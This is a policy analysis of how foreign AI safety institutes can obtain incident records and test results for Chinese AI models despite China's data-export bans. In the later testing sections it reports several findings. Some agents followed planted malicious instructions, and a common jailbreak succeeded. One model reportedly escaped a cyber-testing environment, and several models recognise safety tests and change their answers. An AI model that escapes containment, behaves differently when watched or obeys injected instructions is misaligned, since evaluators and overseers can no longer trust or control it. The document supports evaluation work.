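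Talks between the United States and China have moved faster, though they started from very little. The two governments held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York that included AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

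Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for AI incidents. This is the closest thing yet to an official route for the kind of information an institute wants. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel.

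Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are much easier to share than a developer's logs. When the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The main outcome Bessent reported from the meeting was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, though both had promised one.

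The incident channel avoids the two data bans because it runs between governments. A Chinese developer would report a failure to its own authorities, which would decide what to tell Washington, so no company would hand data to a foreign body. But the American AI centre would learn only what Beijing chose to pass on, and perhaps only what the American officials who received it then chose to share.

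A developer should not treat the channel as permission to write to the US government directly. If the Treasury runs the US side, the developer would be writing to a department that enforces US sanctions.

Memoranda between institutes are a lesser option. The British and American institutes signed one with each other in April 2024 on joint testing and sharing information. A foreign institute could sign a similar memorandum with Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua University, which might help with joint research. But it couldn't lift the bans, because neither Chinese body can give the state's approval.

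### What the China AI Safety and Development Association can do

The same problem applies to CnAISDA, China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that it had no dedicated staff or budget. It has a Tsinghua address and telephone number. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

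According to Elmgren and colleagues' summary, CnAISDA's founding document calls for a global framework for AI safety, coordination among institutes and early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic risks. These are aims for international discussion and don't include reviewing or approving what a Chinese company discloses. Only a law, a regulation or a competent ministry could give a Chinese body that power, and none appears to have given it to CnAISDA. Under the blocking rules, CnAISDA seems able to do no more than convene people.

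CnAISDA can still be useful as a convener. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and both could help an institute's proposal reach the right ministry. CnAISDA's thresholds could become a shared definition of an incident serious enough to report, which the US–China channel lacks. One of its members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, could examine a developer's file and advise MIIT, its parent ministry, on what is safe to release, and MIIT would make the decision.

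### What an agreement would need to say

The agreement should grant approval in advance rather than exempt anyone from needing it. Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the legislature's standing committee must ratify an agreement that departs from Chinese statutes, as an exemption from Articles 36 and 41 probably would. If the competent authority instead promised to approve defined disclosures, it would only be using a power already implicit in both articles.

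MIIT and the CAC would both have to sign the agreement, name a single contact office and accept that this office's approval binds them both. The Justice Ministry should sign too, or at least agree in writing that it won't treat requests under the agreement as improper under Decree 835. The agreement should name the foreign institute and its parent department, and cover any successor, since the American centre has already changed its name twice.

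**Categories of data.** Auditing standards defined working papers, but an AI agreement would need its own list of data, and it makes sense to sort the list by how much review each item needs. A timeline of the failure, test scores and a description of the repair could be sent immediately. Extracts from logs and edited user conversations would need a quick check by the contact office. Model weights, state secrets and details of the developer's chips would be excluded unless both governments agreed otherwise.

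The agreement needs to mention personal information explicitly, because approval under Article 36 doesn't necessarily count as approval under Article 41. The audit protocol's view-only method would suit names and messages that an institute has to see but not keep. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law also lets companies export personal data under conditions set by an international agreement that China has joined, so an agreement with such conditions might replace the CAC's standard contract.

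**Onward use.** The institute would use the records only to study the failure and prevent similar ones. It would need the contact office's consent before giving them to a regulator, a prosecutor or an export control agency. One of the main advantages of an agreement between states is that a government can bind its other departments, which an institute can't do with its own promise. If a court ordered the institute to disclose the records, the agreement should let China suspend further transfers.

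This term would be difficult for the EU's AI Office, which is itself the regulator. The audit agreement is a useful precedent here, because the PCAOB could punish the firms it inspected and share information with the SEC. China accepted these enforcement uses within a field that both sides had defined.

Article 36 refers to equality and reciprocity, and the CSRC presented the audit protocol as binding both sides equally. China would want its own testing bodies to be able to ask about foreign models. Britain could promise to pass on such requests and not to obstruct the answers, but it can't compel a company to reply. The United States would find even that promise hard to make. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist. Elmgren and colleagues point out that the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are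 unclear for a technical subject like AI, and it is bound to discourage exchanges.

**Emergency timing.** The ordinary time limits for criminal evidence total nine months, which is too long when a dangerous agent is still running. An agreement could require an alert within 24 hours and a decision on the first batch of records within, say, three days. Chinese officials may often know about the incident by then because, since November 2025, CAC rules have required most network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. If the contact office missed its deadline, the alert and the timeline could be sent automatically, while everything else waited.

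The agreement should also state that it doesn't cover exchanges that need no approval. Otherwise, Chinese officials might treat the agreement as the only permitted route, much as the 2023 confidentiality rules allow only one route for foreign inspections. Ordinary research requests from the British institute, which probably fall outside both bans now, would then need official consent.

Under these terms, the chatbot developer would have sent the test scores and the description of the repair immediately. It would have submitted the 150 anonymised conversations to one office and had an answer within days. Ofcom would have needed separate consent to see the conversations.

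### Whether either side would want it

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. A standing agreement would create that habit among the officials who approve disclosures, and they would learn from small cases which requests are reasonable. China would gain a say over what data leaves the country, instead of relying on engineers to refuse requests out of fear. It would also get warnings about foreign models that people in China use or that attackers use against Chinese networks.

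Chinese officials still have reasons to hesitate over such agreements. Incident records can expose a developer's methods and hardware, and the US government is trying to slow Chinese AI down. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators attributed the proposal for talks to American fear of losing the AI race and expected more controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

On the American side, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and wants American laboratories to keep their lead. He may therefore not want to ask American companies to answer questions from a Chinese testing body.

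An AI institute that receives a log through a Chinese ministry also can't easily tell whether someone has removed the worst part. PCAOB inspectors could compare an audit file with the company's accounts and question the auditors. The institute could test a public model to see whether the reported failure occurs, but not an unreleased one. An agreement without the right to choose the records and interview the engineers would therefore be much less useful than the audit protocol, and China took longest to concede those rights.

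Britain looks like a more promising first partner than the United States. Its institute has no power to punish developers, its dialogue with China already includes the right ministries, and a narrow agreement on serious incidents would require less of Beijing than the PCAOB did. A full agreement with Washington would face far more suspicion, and the US and Chinese governments have yet to define what counts as an incident.

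## What can be tested or shared without approval

No government has such an agreement with China yet, but a foreign institute can still learn a good deal about Chinese models. The developer doesn't need approval under Article 36 or 41 if nobody provides data stored in mainland China, or if the recipient has no enforcement role.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. An institute that downloads them gets its copy from the platform, so the developer hasn't answered a request or sent the institute anything. Neither ban should apply, even if the institute is the EU's AI Office.

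Article 2 of the Data Security Law allows China to take legal action against people abroad whose handling of data harms its national security or public interest. An official might invoke this against an institute that published a method for breaking a Chinese model's safeguards. But that wouldn't put the developer in breach of Article 36, and China has little power to enforce the law against a foreign government's laboratory.

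The US centre at NIST published its evaluations under its former initials, CAISI. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, or to other companies that host their models. This kept its private test questions from the developers, who could otherwise have trained later models on them. To check its setup, the centre reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

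In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

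The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced these results as proof that "American AI dominates". Readers may reasonably distrust the announcement, but other laboratories can repeat any test whose questions are public, because the weights are public too.

CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and three more Chinese models followed in 2026:

| Model | Results published | Comparison with American models | Other findings |
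|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall | Solved 44% of a private software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a model released 6 months earlier; 4 months earlier for cyber tasks | Resisted all public hijacking attacks, but never refused to help develop software exploits |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (joint test with Britain) | July 2026 | Well behind on cyber tasks, the only kind tested | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

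The centre used item response theory, a method from school exams, to compare models that had been given different tests. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The centre finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher.

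The V4 Pro evaluation also shows why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, included two whose questions weren't public, and found that the model was eight months behind. Z.ai had published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's tests added missing information to the public record without any documents from Beijing.

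UK AISI found a smaller gap for V4 Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model five months behind closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on a long simulated attack. The American figure also covers mathematics, science and software, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Using the developer's own service

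Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before that deadline. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. One test they ran was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

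An institute that opens an ordinary chatbot account on the ordinary terms creates very little risk for the developer, even if the answers come from servers in mainland China. The model generates each answer when the user asks, so the developer isn't handing over a record it already had in storage. The developer may save a copy of the conversation, and a strict official could argue that the copy counts as stored data. But on that reading, DeepSeek would breach Article 36 whenever its chatbot answered a foreign police officer's question, however routine.

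The US centre tests the capabilities of some American models with part of their safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's help. A Chinese developer that gave an institute this kind of special access, or access before release, would be making a private arrangement with a foreign government body. The developer probably still wouldn't need approval to do this for the British or American institute, because neither seems to be a law enforcement body. It would be unwise to do it for the AI Office without approval.

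### What outside tests miss

Testers can find out that a safeguard fails, but without the incident records they can't find out how many users got past it or what the developer did in response. They also can't get a list of the training data from the weights, and they can't access unreleased models.

Testers can create their own incident records. In August 2026 an American security company, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government cyber-testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). A log that a foreign tester makes and keeps on its own servers isn't data stored in China, so Articles 36 and 41 don't prevent the tester from sharing it with anyone.

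Tests of downloaded weights may also be misleading about the service that most people use. A developer can add filters and monitoring to its own service that don't come with the weights, and CAISI warns that security and safeguard results in particular may differ for that service. But anyone who runs the weights privately can remove the model's built-in refusals, which CAISI didn't try to do.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising a test and adjusting its answers, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and V4 Pro scored 17%. The American model Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. Still, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary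 evaluations may miss. Internal test logs, which an institute can get only from the developer, might help to settle such doubts.

This kind of testing depends on Chinese developers continuing to release their weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think Beijing may soon change its rules as the models approach the frontier. If Beijing restricted open releases, institutes would have to ask developers for much more.

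### Publishing to everyone

A developer probably doesn't "provide" data to a law enforcement body by posting a safety report on its website, even though it knows the AI Office can read the report.

Article 3 of the Data Security Law lists providing (提供) and public disclosure (公开) separately, and the law uses the two words differently elsewhere. Article 38 forbids state bodies to illegally provide confidential data "to others" (向他人提供), while the rules on releasing government data to the public use 公开. Article 36 also uses 提供 and names a particular kind of recipient. If publishing data counted as providing it under Article 36, every Chinese company with a website would need approval to run it, since foreign police can read websites.

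However, publishing data can count as providing it, at least under some parts of the law. Article 46 penalizes companies that unlawfully provide important data "abroad" (向境外提供), and an official would be unlikely to accept that a company had avoided doing so by posting the data online for anyone in the world to download.

Timing may decide whether posting a report online counts as providing it to a foreign authority. If the AI Office asks for an incident report on Monday and the developer posts it online on Tuesday, a Chinese official could fairly call this an answer to the AI Office. A developer that publishes such reports every quarter, before anyone asks, is in a much better position. A password-protected page that only the institute can open isn't publication.

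Publication works best for test scores, descriptions of safeguards and technical accounts of failures. It works poorly for user conversations, because Article 25 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to get each person's separate consent before making their personal information public.

Developers also choose what to publish. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* collects what DeepSeek has disclosed about its training data. DeepSeek says it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books. It says some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but that it didn't include such material on purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An outsider can't settle this from DeepSeek's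 description and would need to see the training data or the records of how DeepSeek collected it.

### Chinese test results

A developer can give logs or an unreleased model to a Chinese testing body without triggering either ban, because the recipient isn't foreign. Foreign institutes can then read whatever that body publishes.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's July 2025 tests of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". For 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

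CAICT doesn't name the models in most of the results it reports, which makes them much less useful to a foreign institute. For example, it reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, but an institute would have to test every plausible candidate to identify the model. One exception is a finding by CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT couldn't simply send the missing names to the AI Office, because the Article 36 ban also applies to it as an organisation in China.

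Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more open. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

With shared software, a foreign institute could also send its test questions to a Chinese laboratory, which would run them and publish the scores. Neither ban covers data sent into China. The institute would have to trust the laboratory to run the tests properly, and its questions would no longer be secret, but it could learn something about a model it isn't allowed to hold.

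### Researchers and independent evaluators

Neither ban covers unpublished data that a developer gives to a foreign university or testing company for research. State funding alone doesn't make a university a law enforcement body. Chinese law encourages such work in general terms. Article 11 of the Data Security Law favours international exchanges on data security, and Article 18 supports cooperation between companies and research institutions in assessing data security risks. These are policy statements, and a developer can't rely on them as exemptions.

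As with an institute, the developer needs to know whether a testing company passes data to a regulator. If the company has promised to tell the AI Office about any serious weakness it finds, the developer should get approval before sending it logs, or choose another evaluator.

The ban shouldn't extend to every recipient that a court might one day order to hand over its files. Nearly every university and company could receive such an order, so the ban would cover almost all foreign research. A definite reporting duty, or a regulator's request that the developer knows about, is a much better reason to treat the evaluator as part of the regulator.

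The case is harder when developers usually file an evaluator's reports with regulators. The developer can probably share the data with the evaluator first, then seek approval before filing the report.

Developers can reduce the risk by giving evaluators access to a model instead of the company's records. The evaluator then mostly reports its own observations, which it recorded outside China. A contract that specifies who sees drafts and what the evaluator must report would also help. In a joint research group, the developer should check who can open the shared folder. If one member works for the AI Office, putting a log in that folder may count as providing it to the AI Office.

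### Answers from staff

Engineers often discuss their work with foreign colleagues at conferences. The two bans probably don't apply to these conversations, or to slides the engineer sends, if the colleague works for a university or the British institute.

An engineer is safer speaking to a regulator from memory than writing, because speaking from memory arguably isn't providing data. An email with the same answer is itself a record, and the company probably stores it in China. The regulator's notes of a conversation don't raise this problem, because the regulator makes and keeps them abroad.

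A Chinese official could reply that the ban would mean little if an engineer could memorise a log and recite it. This argument is strongest when the answer includes exact times or quotes users' messages, and much weaker when the engineer explains in general terms how the company tests for dangerous abilities, especially if the company has already published a paper on the subject. Before a call with the AI Office, a developer could therefore agree to discuss its methods and published results, and to put off discussing any particular incident until it has approval. In a criminal investigation, even a general answer from memory may need approval, because the Criminal Assistance Law covers testimony.

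### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations signed voluntary commitments that include sharing safety information. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which signatories promise to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, unless this would increase the risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. If they can't publish details, they should still share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

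The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Z.ai is China. The word "including" leaves room for other trusted actors, such as the British institute, but Z.ai didn't promise to send that institute anything. The commitments also mention outside evaluations by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", which in Z.ai's case gives Beijing a say in the choice. An institute could cite the commitments when it asks for a log, but complying would still be voluntary, and the commitments can't replace an approval that Article 36 requires.

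The commitments have produced little so far. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT.

### Other Chinese limits

A disclosure that avoids both bans can still break other Chinese laws, most of which apply whoever the recipient is.

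- The state secrets law prohibits sending state secrets abroad without approval, including any that appear in an AI company's files.
- "Important data" still needs a security assessment, and a company that sends it abroad without one risks a fine of up to RMB 10 million.
- The ordinary procedures for exporting personal information still apply too.
- Export controls can require a licence for certain technologies, and a draft of October 2026 would add 23 in AI while exempting technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne.
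- Under the Counter-Espionage Law, as amended in 2023, illegally giving a foreign organisation documents or data that concern national security can count as espionage even if they aren't state secrets.
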